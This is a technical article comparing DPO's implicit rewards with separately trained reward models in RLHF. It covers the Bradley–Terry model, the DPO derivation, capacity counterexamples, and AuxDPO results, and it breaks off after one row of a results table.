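# Implicit Rewards in the Policy Network versus Separate Reward Models

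## How a policy can serve as its own reward model

In preference training, developers adjust a language model toward the responses people prefer. This usually comes after pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text, and supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to imitate good answers to a set of prompts. The data for preference training are comparisons in which someone marks the better of two answers to the same prompt.

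Developers can use these comparisons in two ways. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they first train a separate network, the reward model, to score responses, and then train the language model to produce responses that score well. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. It treats a function of the language model's own probabilities as the score, so the same network both generates and scores responses. The method spread quickly because it is simple and takes little compute. In *Lecture 6* of a course on RLHF, Lambert lists Olmo 3, SmolLM 3, Nemotron 3 and LFM2 among the 2025 models whose developers used DPO or a variant, though he calls it a path to a solid model rather than to the best one.

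A short derivation shows whether this double use of the weights changes what the network learns. The *policy* is the language model being trained, and $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability it assigns to response $y$ given prompt $x$. The *reference model* $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from which training starts.

### Preference pairs and the explicit reward model

A preference pair consists of a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$. In the standard method, the fine-tuned model generates both responses and a human labeller chooses between them. One dataset that Rafailov and colleagues used, Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogues, contains 170,000 conversations that each end in such a pair. In many newer datasets, a strong language model labels the pairs instead of a person.

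To get from choices to scores, nearly all of this work relies on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that each response has a hidden true reward $r^*(x,y)$ and that the difference in rewards fixes the chance of each choice:

$$p^*(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r^*(x,y_1) - r^*(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A response whose reward is one point higher has a 73% chance, and one whose reward is two points higher has an 88% chance. The assumption rules out cycles, in which people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. It is also doubtful for data pooled from many raters. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) notes this problem but still uses the assumption for most of its analysis.

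Fitting a reward model $r_\phi$ then means choosing its weights $\phi$ so that the observed choices become as likely as possible, which amounts to minimizing the Bradley–Terry loss over the dataset $\mathcal{D}$:

$$\mathcal{L}(r_\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big].$$

This is logistic regression on reward differences. Adding the same amount to the score of every response to a prompt doesn't change the loss, so comparisons can determine rewards only up to a constant for each prompt, a property DPO depends on.

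The explicit reward model is a language model with a different last step. A language model turns the text so far into a hidden state, a long vector of numbers, and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix to get a score for every possible next token. To build a reward model, developers usually copy the fine-tuned model and replace that last step with a single linear layer, which outputs one number for the whole response. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, write this number as $r(x,y) = \langle u, h_{x,y}\rangle$, where $h_{x,y}$ is the hidden state after the network has processed the whole prompt and response and $u$ is a vector of trainable weights.

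### The objective, and what PPO does with it

With a reward model in hand, the second stage of RLHF looks for the policy that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

The left-hand term is the average score of the policy's responses. The KL divergence on the right measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model. It is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over responses drawn from the policy, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. The coefficient $\beta$ controls how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence. Without the penalty, the policy could produce texts unlike any the reward model saw in training, where its scores are unreliable, or repeat a few high-scoring answers.

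Generated text is discrete, so we can't directly differentiate this objective through the sampled words. The usual tool is Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that Schulman and colleagues published in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). In each round of PPO, the current policy generates a fresh batch of responses, the reward model scores them, and the training code subtracts $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ from each score. Another network, the value function, estimates the expected reward from each point in a response, and the advantage is the outcome minus this estimate. Gradient steps raise the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lower that of tokens with a negative one. To keep a round from moving the policy too far, PPO clips the ratio between a token's new and old probability to a narrow band around 1, so that changes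 beyond the band bring no further gain in PPO's training objective. In *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), Xiao, Wang and colleagues count four models in memory during a PPO run, compared with two for DPO.

### Deriving DPO

The derivation begins with the same objective and solves it on paper. Take one prompt, leave it out of the notation, and let $r$ be any reward function. The quantity to maximize is $\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\,r(y) - \beta\log(\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y))\,]$. Dividing by $-\beta$ turns this into a minimization, and writing $r/\beta$ as $\log e^{r/\beta}$ folds everything into one logarithm:

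$$\min_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}\right].$$

This would be a KL divergence if the denominator were a probability distribution. It is not one, because its values do not sum to 1 over all responses. Dividing it by its own sum, $Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$, makes it one. Call the normalized distribution $\pi^*$. The expression to minimize is now $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*) - \log Z$, and $Z$ does not depend on $\pi$. Since a KL divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when its two arguments are identical (Gibbs' inequality), the best policy is $\pi^*$ itself:

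$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}.$$

The optimum is therefore the reference model with every response's probability multiplied by an exponential of its reward and then rescaled. Reinforcement learning researchers had this formula well before DPO, but they could not use it directly on language models because $Z$ is a sum over every possible response. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) limits summaries to 53 tokens in one of its experiments. Even at that length, a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{249}$ possible summaries.

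Rafailov and colleagues avoid the sum by running the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(y) = \beta\,\big[\log\pi^*(y) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y) + \log Z\big].$$

The troublesome $Z$ is still there, but it is the same number for every response to a given prompt, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for one prompt. In the subtraction it cancels:

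$$p^*(y_1\succ y_2) = \sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_2)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}\right).$$

Everything left on the right is a probability that a language model can compute in one pass over the text. The last step puts the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ where $\pi^*$ stands. With the prompt back in the notation, each of the two terms in the brackets becomes an *implicit reward* $\hat r_\theta(x,y)$, which is $\beta$ times the logarithm of the policy's probability $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ divided by the reference model's probability for the same response. The same loss that fits a reward model then fits the policy to the data:

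$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\big].$$

At the start of training the policy equals the reference model, so every implicit reward is zero and the loss gives the preferred response in each pair a 50% chance of winning. Each gradient step raises the log-probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, with a weight of $\sigma(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_w))$. The weight starts at one half, approaches zero for pairs that the implicit reward orders correctly by a wide margin, and approaches one for pairs that it orders incorrectly by a wide margin. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting. Training requires no text generation, and because the reference model never changes, its log-probabilities can be cached before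 training starts.

Set side by side, the two kinds of reward model share almost everything. Razin and colleagues stress that developers can train both from the same starting network, on the same pairs, with the same loss, and that only the formula for the score differs. The explicit reward takes one hidden state at the end of the response and applies a linear layer of its own. The implicit reward is a sum over tokens, because the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

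$$\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta\sum_{k}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_k\mid x,y_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_k\mid x,y_{<k})}.$$

Here $y_k$ is the $k$-th token and $y_{<k}$ the tokens before it. Each term comes from the hidden state just before a token and from that token's own row in the unembedding matrix, the part of the network that an explicit reward model throws away. (Later variants drop the reference model from this score or divide it by the response's length.)

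### An example with three responses

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C. The reference model gives them probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, their true rewards are 1, 2 and 0, and $\beta$ is 1. Multiplying each probability by the exponential of its reward gives 1.359, 2.217 and 0.200, which sum to $Z = 3.776$. Dividing by that sum gives the optimal policy:

| Response | Reference probability | True reward | Optimal probability | Log-ratio |
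|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1 | 0.36 | −0.33 |
| B | 0.3 | 2 | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| C | 0.2 | 0 | 0.05 | −1.33 |

Each log-ratio in the last column is the true reward minus $\log Z$, which is 1.33 here, so B still leads A by exactly one point and C by exactly two. The two sets of probabilities are enough to work out every reward difference, and those differences give every preference probability. People choose B over A 73% of the time and B over C 88% of the time.

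The example also shows how the KL penalty works. The optimal policy has an average reward of 1.53 and a penalty of 0.21, for a total of 1.33. A policy that always answered B would get the full reward of 2, but a penalty of 1.20 would reduce its total to 0.80, below the reference model's 1.10. Halving $\beta$ weakens the penalty and shifts the optimal probabilities to 0.18, 0.81 and 0.01.

### What the equivalence with RLHF assumes

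Rafailov and colleagues prove that writing rewards as log-ratios loses no generality. If the reference model gives every response nonzero probability, then for any reward function there is exactly one policy whose log-ratio to the reference model, times $\beta$, matches the reward up to a constant for each prompt. They therefore present DPO as a way to optimize the same objective as RLHF. But the proof covers all possible policies, while a real network can represent only some of them, and data and optimizers impose further limits.

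In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) describe conditions under which the equivalence does hold. RLHF and DPO both reach the optimal value if the reward network can represent the true reward, the policy network can represent the optimal policy (both are then *realizable*), preference data are unlimited, and both methods find the exact optimum of their loss. The three-response example shows why the amount of data matters. With enough comparisons of A and B, the share of choices for B settles at 73%, and only a reward difference of one point yields that share. With ten comparisons, the share might be 60% or 90%, and the fitted difference would be 0.4 or 2.2.

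Unlimited data help only with responses that the data contain. A response that the reference model almost never generates will rarely appear in pairs sampled from it, so the loss barely constrains that response's implicit reward. Song and colleagues express this as a global coverage condition, which requires the ratio $\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ to stay below some constant $C$ for every policy under consideration. They note that the common claim that DPO and RLHF are equivalent assumes more than this, because it requires the implicit reward to be correct for every prompt and response. Supervised learning guarantees only a small average error on the distribution that supplied the data. They prove that, with this weaker guarantee, DPO needs global coverage to come close to the optimum, whereas RLHF needs coverage only for policies near the reference model, provided the reward model's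 scores are bounded.

A second, narrower sense of equivalence is easy to confuse with the first. Swamy and colleagues prove that RLHF and DPO return the same policy as each other on any dataset, however small or patchy, provided that the explicit reward model can express exactly the same reward functions as the policy's log-ratios and that the policy network can represent the resulting optimum. This is because the maximum likelihood fit depends on the data and the set of candidate rewards, not on how those rewards are parameterized. If the data are poor, both methods make the same mistake. Scarce data alone therefore cannot make their policies differ. They differ only if the two networks are biased toward different reward functions, one of them cannot express the optimum, or the optimizers stop short.

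None of these conditions holds exactly in practice. Shi and colleagues cite OpenAI's early work on instruction following, which used a 6-billion-parameter reward model to train a 175-billion-parameter policy. Even on the same backbone, a linear layer on a hidden state and a sum of token log-ratios express different families of functions. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives an example in which DPO goes wrong despite unlimited data, exact optimization and global coverage, because the policy class is too small to contain the optimum. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that the equivalence also requires a condition on the reference model that does not appear in Shi and colleagues' result.

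### Why an error in the reward is an error in behaviour

Any policy, good or bad, is the exact optimum of the KL-regularized objective for its own implicit reward, as long as it gives some probability to every response the reference model can produce. Substituting that reward into the formula for the optimum returns the same policy, because the exponential undoes the logarithm, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ cancels, and $Z$ equals 1. This holds before training, when the implicit reward is zero everywhere, and at every step afterwards. *From $r$ to $Q^*$* (2024) shows a similar correspondence for single tokens. In the tree of possible texts, each reward function matches exactly one optimal Q-function, which gives the total future reward that each next token can lead to.

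A DPO run therefore has no separate step that fits the policy to the reward. The implicit reward of a response is $\beta$ times the log of the ratio between its probability under the policy and its probability under the reference model, so the reward rises only when the policy's probability does. If the implicit reward overstates the difference between two responses by $\delta$, the policy's odds between them are off by a factor of $e^{\delta/\beta}$. Suppose people are indifferent between two answers, but the implicit reward puts one half a point ahead. As a prediction of human choices, this is a mild error, 62% instead of 50%. But at $\beta = 0.1$, the default Rafailov and colleagues used, it multiplies the policy's odds of giving that answer over the other by 148. At $\beta = 0.5$, their setting for summarization, the factor is 2.7.

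RLHF would amplify the same error by the same factor if its second stage found the exact optimum. But because the stages are separate, developers can test the reward model on held-out pairs before training the policy, and replace it if it fails. They can also stop PPO early so that the policy never fully exploits a mistaken score. Song and colleagues point out that practitioners routinely clip or normalize the reward model's outputs, which limits the effect of any one error, and that log-ratios have no such natural bound. The drawback of separate stages is that PPO may fail to reach the optimum of a good reward model, whereas a DPO policy is always optimal for its own implicit reward.

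### Three measures of distortion

Studies that compare the two approaches use similar names for different measures, and a method can do well on one measure but poorly on another.

*Ranking accuracy on unseen pairs* is the share of held-out preference pairs in which the preferred response has a higher reward than the rejected one, with ties counting as half. Razin and colleagues use this definition. It is the most common measure because it requires only labelled pairs and applies equally to explicit and implicit rewards. It does not measure how far apart the two rewards are.

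*Error in reward differences on the policy's own samples* does take account of distance. One draws two responses from the trained policy, compares the learned difference in reward with the true one, and averages the square:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y,y'\sim\pi}\Big[\big((\hat r(x,y)-\hat r(x,y')) - (r^*(x,y)-r^*(x,y'))\big)^2\Big].$$

Using differences removes the arbitrary constant for each prompt. Sampling from the policy focuses on text the model produces. A term of this form appears in Shi and colleagues' analysis of online DPO (DPO on pairs sampled during training), where it controls how far the training loss departs from the objective it is a proxy for.

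*The true value of the final policy* is that goal: the KL-regularized objective with the true reward in place of the learned one,

$$V(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r^*(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\Big].$$

By the same algebra that produced the optimum, a policy's shortfall from the best possible value equals $\beta$ times its KL divergence from $\pi^*$.

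The three-response example shows how much these measures can differ. In each row below, the policy is exactly optimal for the learned rewards, as a DPO policy always is.

| Learned rewards for A, B, C | Policy | Ranking accuracy | Squared error on own samples | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 (untrained) | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 50% | 0.98 | 1.10 |
| 1, 2, 0 (correct) | 0.36, 0.59, 0.05 | 100% | 0 | 1.33 |
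| 1, 2, 1.5 (C too high) | 0.30, 0.50, 0.20 | 67% | 0.72 | 1.20 |
| 1, 5, 0 (B too high) | 0.03, 0.97, under 0.01 | 100% | 0.59 | 0.93 |

The last policy ranks every pair correctly but has the lowest true value of the four, below that of the untrained model. Its learned reward favours the right response but exaggerates the margin, and this makes the policy's KL divergence far too large. Its error on pairs of its own samples is modest because it now produces B nearly every time, and the reward difference between two copies of B is always zero. Song and colleagues therefore bound the loss of true value using pairs with one response from the trained policy and one from the optimal policy, so that the bound includes errors on good answers the trained policy has stopped giving.

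True value is the most important measure and the hardest to obtain, because $r^*$ is unknown outside constructed tasks. Rafailov and colleagues could compute both of its terms for movie reviews, where they used a sentiment classifier as the true reward. For summaries and dialogue they instead used win rates, the share of cases in which GPT-4, with human raters as a check, judged a policy's response better than a fixed alternative. Win rates don't subtract the KL term, so a policy like the one in the last row of the table would score very well.

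## What a policy network can and cannot represent as a reward

With unlimited comparisons and an optimizer that always found the exact minimum of its loss, RLHF and DPO could differ only because of capacity, the range of functions that a network can represent with some setting of its weights. The explicit reward model can represent a limited set of reward functions. The policy network can represent a limited set of policies, and since each policy has its own implicit reward, this also gives it a set of reward functions. Shi and colleagues analyze the combinations of adequate and inadequate networks, and judge each method by the true value of its final policy.

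If both networks are adequate, both methods reach the optimum. To see why they separate otherwise, compare the directions in which they move the weights. For two responses $y$ and $y'$ to one prompt, let $\Delta r^*$ be the difference in true reward and $\Delta\hat r_\theta$ the difference in implicit reward. A gradient step on the DPO loss moves the weights along

$$\mathbb{E}_{(y,y')\sim\text{data}}\big[\big(\sigma(\Delta r^*)-\sigma(\Delta\hat r_\theta)\big)\,\nabla\Delta\hat r_\theta\big],$$

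while the direction that raises true value fastest is

$$\frac{1}{2\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\big(\Delta r^*-\Delta\hat r_\theta\big)\,\nabla\Delta\hat r_\theta\big].$$

Both expressions are zero when the implicit differences equal the true ones for every pair. If no setting of the weights achieves this, the two expressions are usually zero at different weights, partly because DPO averages over the pairs in the dataset while the true value depends on the policy's own samples. The sigmoid also flattens large differences. Raising a reward gap from 4 to 8 only moves the preference probability from 98.2% to just under 100%, so a change that greatly affects the value barely affects the DPO loss.

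Online DPO removes the mismatch in the data by drawing pairs from the current policy. A sampling scheme called PILAF also counteracts the flattening. It sometimes draws one response from a version of the policy pushed further from the reference model and the other from a version pulled closer to it, which makes pairs with large reward gaps more common. Shi and colleagues prove that with this sampler, the gradient of online DPO matches the gradient of true value, up to a step size for each prompt and a remainder. The remainder can become large when rewards span a wide range or when the implicit reward fits them badly, as it must if the policy network is too small.

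### A policy network that is too small

The simplest counterexample has one prompt and three responses. A and B both have true reward $r$, and C has true reward 0. The reference model gives each response a probability of one third. The policy has one adjustable number $t$, and its probabilities for A, B and C are proportional to $e^t$, $e^{-t}$ and 1.

Up to a constant, the implicit rewards of A, B and C are therefore $\beta t$, $-\beta t$ and 0. C lies halfway between A and B, so no value of $t$ ranks both good responses above the bad one. The DPO loss is symmetric around $t=0$ and has its minimum there for any $r$ and $\beta$. DPO therefore returns the reference model, which produces C a third of the time.

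RLHF can do better with the same policy network. Its reward model represents the rewards exactly, and its second stage searches for the available policy with the highest value. That policy may strongly favor one of the two good answers, A and B. At $t=2$, the probabilities are 87% for A, 2% for B and 12% for C (they add to 101% because of rounding), so the policy rarely produces B but also avoids most of the bad answers. At $t=-2$, the probabilities of A and B are swapped. A short calculation shows that favoring one good answer in this way increases the reward by more than the KL penalty whenever $r$ is more than three times $\beta$, and that the probability of C approaches zero as $\beta$ does. DPO does not select this lopsided policy because its implicit reward corresponds to a strong preference between A and B, and people have no such preference.

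Fresh samples don't help here. Shi and colleagues set $r=12$ and $\beta=1$, limited $t$ to the range from −2 to 2, and computed the gradients numerically. Online DPO with the PILAF sampler and ordinary DPO ended at the same policy, which has a true value of 8, compared with about 9.9 for the best policy in the range. In general, when the reward model is adequate and the policy network is not, RLHF finds the best policy that the network can represent, and neither form of DPO can do better.

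### A reward model that is too small

If the restrictions are swapped, the policy network can represent any distribution over A, B and C, but the explicit reward model must score C halfway between A and B. The reward model then fits the comparisons best by giving all three the same score. The second stage of RLHF cannot raise the reward by changing the policy, so it returns the reference model.

DPO does not have this bottleneck. With $r$ equal to $\beta$, it learns the optimal policy, which gives A and B 42% each and C 16%. The general result reverses the previous one. When the policy network is adequate, DPO can reach the optimum and RLHF can at best match it, because a reward model can lose preference information that the second stage cannot recover.

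This situation could arise when developers train a large policy against a much smaller reward model. Shi and colleagues consider it less common than the opposite, because a policy must encode a reward token by token. The probability of each early token has to account for all the continuations the reference model might produce, so a simple reward can require a complicated policy.

### When both are too small

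The outcome now depends on how the two sets of reward functions are related. If the sets are identical, the equivalence that Swamy and colleagues proved still holds under misspecification, and RLHF and DPO return the same policy.

Online DPO can beat both methods in this case. In one example, the policy family still has the single number $t$, the reward model is restricted to the same functions, and the true rewards of A, B and C are 24, 12 and 0, with $\beta=1$. Comparisons between A and either of the others raise $t$. Comparisons between B and C lower it, because B has the higher reward and a higher $t$ makes B less likely. With all pairs equally common, DPO converges to about $t=0.76$, where A has a probability of 59% and the expected reward is 15.8. Online DPO samples pairs from the current policy, so as A becomes more likely, B becomes rare and so do the comparisons that lower $t$. Online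 DPO therefore reaches the maximum allowed value, $t=2$, where the expected reward is 21.0.

When the set of rewards one network can represent contains the other's, either RLHF or DPO can perform better. In one construction by Shi and colleagues, A and B have reward 1, C has reward 0, and $\beta$ is 0.1. The reward model can express only one function, which wrongly scores A above B. RLHF reaches a value of 0.729 with this reward and DPO only 0.667, because the error pushes the policy toward one good answer and away from C. In another construction, the reward model is more expressive than the policy network. The learned reward puts A and B two points above C instead of one, and the policy network can represent only policies that already lean heavily toward A. Optimizing the exaggerated reward pushes the policy further from the reference model than DPO does, so RLHF performs worse.

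| What the networks can represent | Result with unlimited data and exact optimization |
|---|---|
| True reward and optimal policy | RLHF and DPO both reach the optimum |
| True reward only | RLHF is at least as good as DPO and online DPO |
| Optimal policy only | DPO is at least as good as RLHF |
| Neither, same set of rewards | RLHF and DPO are equal; online DPO can beat both |
| Neither, one set inside the other | Either RLHF or DPO can win |

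The inequalities in the table hold generally, but the strict gaps come from constructions with three responses. These constructions establish that a gap can exist, but not how large it would be in a language model.

### Tests with frozen layers

Shi and colleagues looked for these gaps in real networks using GPT-2-Large, a 774-million-parameter language model from 2019. They first fine-tuned it on 5,000 question-and-answer samples from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset about the safety of responses. A separate GPT-2-Large model, already trained to score harmlessness, served as the true reward. Because they knew the true reward, they could compute exact preference probabilities for each pair instead of relying on noisy labels. For the second stage of RLHF, they used a pairwise policy-gradient method instead of PPO for stability. They repeated every run with three random seeds.

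They then varied capacity by freezing layers. They let the strong policy update all its weights but froze the first half of the weak policy's blocks. In the strong-reward condition, RLHF used the true reward. For the weak reward, they trained only a linear layer and the last block of the fine-tuned model on the dataset's labels for which response was safer.

RLHF did better than online DPO with a weak policy and a strong reward, and worse with a strong policy and a weak reward, as the theory predicts. When both were weak, there was still a gap between the methods, which Shi and colleagues attribute to the reward model being too weak. They also tested strong policy and reward networks with the true reward scaled by 0.4, 1 and 4. RLHF's advantage over online DPO grew with the scale. This fits the theorem about the PILAF sampler, although these runs used plain samples from the current policy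 (the two sampling methods are nearly the same at $\beta=0.1$).

The experiments support the direction of the results more than their size. Giving RLHF the true reward removes the reward-learning stage and all of its errors. The weak reward model was trained on a finite set of labels, so some of its errors come from the limited data. Online DPO took its preference probabilities from the true reward throughout. In practice, labels for fresh samples usually come from a learned reward model or a judge, so a developer whose reward model is too weak could not count on online DPO having the same advantage.

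### DPO as a weighted projection

The three-response counterexample depends on a tie between A and B, and the worst DPO does there is to leave the policy unchanged. Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, show that it can also make a policy worse than the one it started from. They begin with a general description of what DPO computes. Let $n_{x,y,y'}$ be the number of times the dataset compares responses $y$ and $y'$ to prompt $x$, let $p^*$ be the true preference probability and let $p_r$ be the probability implied by a reward $r$. With unlimited data in these proportions, the implicit reward that DPO learns is

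$$\hat r_{\text{DPO}} = \arg\min_{r\in\mathcal{R}}\;\sum_{x,y,y'} n_{x,y,y'}\; \mathrm{KL}\big(p^*(y\succ y'\mid x)\,\|\,p_r(y\succ y'\mid x)\big),$$

where $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of implicit rewards that the policy network can represent. The proof takes two lines, since the logistic loss equals this sum plus a term that doesn't depend on the policy.

Geometrically, a reward function is a point in a space with one dimension for every combination of prompt and response. The rewards in $\mathcal{R}$ form a surface in that space, with at most as many dimensions as the network has weights. DPO projects the true reward onto this surface. If the true reward is already on the surface, the projection leaves it unchanged whatever the counts $n$ are. Otherwise, the counts determine which point on the surface the projection gives.

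The same policy family shows how much they can matter. Its probabilities are proportional to $e^t$, $e^{-t}$ and 1, and the reference model is uniform. The true rewards of A, B and C are now 1, 2 and 0, as in the previous section. With $\beta = 2$, the implicit rewards are $2t$, $-2t$ and 0.

Suppose nearly all comparisons are between A and C. The true gap between them is 1, so DPO sets $2t=1$, and $t=0.5$. This value is correct for the gap between A and C, but it gives B, the best response, an implicit reward of −1, the lowest of the three. The policy now gives A a probability of 51% and B only 19%, and the expected reward falls from 1 to 0.88. If all the comparisons are between A and B instead, the true gap is −1 and the implicit gap is $4t$, so DPO learns $t=-0.25$. B becomes the most likely response, and the expected reward rises from 1 to 1.09.

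| Training | $t$ | Probabilities of A, B, C | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference model) | 0 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.00 |
| DPO, almost only A–C pairs | 0.50 | 0.51, 0.19, 0.31 | 0.88 |
| DPO, all pairs equally often | −0.21 | 0.27, 0.41, 0.33 | 1.08 |
| DPO, only A–B pairs | −0.25 | 0.25, 0.42, 0.33 | 1.09 |
| RLHF with the true reward, large-$\beta$ approximation | −0.25 | 0.25, 0.42, 0.33 | 1.09 |
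| RLHF with the true reward, exact | −0.33 | 0.23, 0.45, 0.32 | 1.13 |
| Optimal policy without restrictions | – | 0.31, 0.51, 0.19 | 1.32 |

RLHF with an accurate reward cannot cause a loss of expected reward like the one in the second row. The reference model is one of the available policies, and its KL penalty is zero. Any policy that scores higher on the KL-penalized objective must therefore have an expected reward at least as high as the reference model's.

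The reversal occurs only when the comparisons are quite lopsided. If A–B and B–C pairs are equally common, DPO moves in the wrong direction only once A–C pairs exceed about 65% of the data. Sampling pairs independently from the uniform reference model would keep A–C pairs far below that share, but datasets assembled by filtering or by design could reach it. It is hard to say what the equivalent imbalance would look like across millions of possible responses. In a talk on this work, *Your DPO Algorithm is Secretly a Misspecified Reward Estimator*, Gopalan calls the sensitivity to the data more disturbing than the reversal itself, because there is generally no way to predict whether the outcome will be good or bad.

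A smaller $\beta$ widens the gap between the methods. At $\beta=0.1$, training with DPO on the same A–C comparisons gives $t=10$, and the policy answers A almost every time, for an expected reward of 1. A policy trained with RLHF would answer B almost every time, for an expected reward of nearly 2.

The choice of comparisons also matters, though less, when the policy network can represent the optimal policy. In *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, Han, Goyal and Ma (2026) consider developers who can generate many responses cheaply but can pay for only a limited number of labels. Assuming that the policy class contains the optimum, they derive matching upper and lower bounds on how far a DPO policy falls short of it, and use them to choose the most informative pairs. Under that assumption, DPO reaches the optimum with enough labels if the pairs identify the policy's parameters,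 and a better choice of pairs reduces the number of labels needed. If the policy class doesn't contain the optimum, the choice of pairs also affects which policy DPO approaches, so a choice that saves labels in theory might change the result in unintended ways.

### AuxDPO and the large-beta approximation

Gopalan and colleagues propose a repair called AuxDPO. It starts from the observation that a restricted policy network cannot make use of everything in a reward function. Near the reference model, the expected reward changes with the weights in the direction

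$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[r(y)\,\nabla\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big],$$

and if $\beta$ is large enough to keep the policy close to the reference model, the RLHF solution depends on the reward only through this expression. Two rewards that give the same direction lead to the same policy. An offset $\delta$ that contributes zero to the expression can therefore be added to the reward without changing the RLHF solution, at least approximately.

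In the three-response example, a small increase in $t$ raises the log-probability of A and lowers that of B by equal amounts, and leaves C where it was. The offsets that cancel are the ones with equal values for A and B. The true rewards split accordingly:

$$(1,\,2,\,0) = (-0.5,\;0.5,\;0) + (1.5,\;1.5,\;0).$$

The first part equals the implicit reward at $t=-0.25$, and the second is a harmless offset. With A–C pairs, DPO wrongly fit A's lead over C by changing $t$, when the offset could have accounted for it.

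AuxDPO makes such offsets available during training. Each response in the dataset gets an extra trainable number $\delta$, which the loss adds to its implicit reward:

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x_i,y_{w,i})-\hat r_\theta(x_i,y_{l,i})+\delta_{w,i}-\delta_{l,i}\big)\;+\;\lambda\,\Big\|\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{j=1}^{2n}\delta_j\,\nabla\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_j\mid x_j)\Big\|^2.$$

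Here $n$ is the number of pairs and $j$ runs over all $2n$ responses. The penalty discourages offsets that would have changed the policy if they had been part of the reward. Without it, the offsets could fit the comparisons alone and the policy might learn nothing. Only the policy is used after training. In the idealized version, the policy and offsets together can represent every reward function, so the fit is exact and the relative frequency of the pairs no longer matters.

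In simulated runs of the three-response example, AuxDPO earned a higher expected reward than DPO when the comparisons were uneven. With 50 comparisons of A and C and five of each other pair, DPO reached $t=0.40$ and an expected reward of 0.895, while AuxDPO reached $t=-0.50$ and 1.199. With ten comparisons of every pair, DPO reached $t=-0.43$ and 1.17, while AuxDPO stayed at $t=-0.50$.

AuxDPO's value of $t$, −0.50, is the large-$\beta$ approximation to the RLHF optimum. The reported DPO results fit $\beta=1$, and maximizing the KL-regularized objective exactly at that $\beta$ gives $t$ close to −1.0, twice as far from the reference model, and an expected reward of 1.42. The difference in true value is smaller, about 1.12 compared with 1.15, because the exact optimum also has a larger KL penalty. The offset that was assumed to be harmless causes the error. It reflects that C is worse than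 both A and B, and once $t$ has moved away from zero, moving it further reduces the probability of C.

The approximation fails for the tied rewards in Shi and colleagues' counterexample. When A and B both have reward $r$ and C has 0, the entire reward counts as an offset, so the local formula puts the RLHF solution at the reference model. As shown above, the exact solution moves away from the reference model once $r$ exceeds $3\beta$. At $\beta=0.1$, a common setting, any reward gap above 0.3 is enough. Gopalan and colleagues prove that a large enough $\beta$ makes the approximation error arbitrarily small and brings AuxDPO correspondingly close to the RLHF policy, but they don't establish that the values used in practice are large enough.

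On language models, AuxDPO did better than DPO in all the reported comparisons. Gopalan and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3 0.6B, either on part of the benchmark they tested on or on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset. One benchmark was MMLU-Pro, a set of about 12,000 exam-style questions with ten answer options each. The 8-billion-parameter Llama answered 25.4% of them correctly before preference training. The results afterwards were:

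| Training data | DPO | AuxDPO |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro questions, right answer paired with a wrong one | 46.6% | 52.0% |
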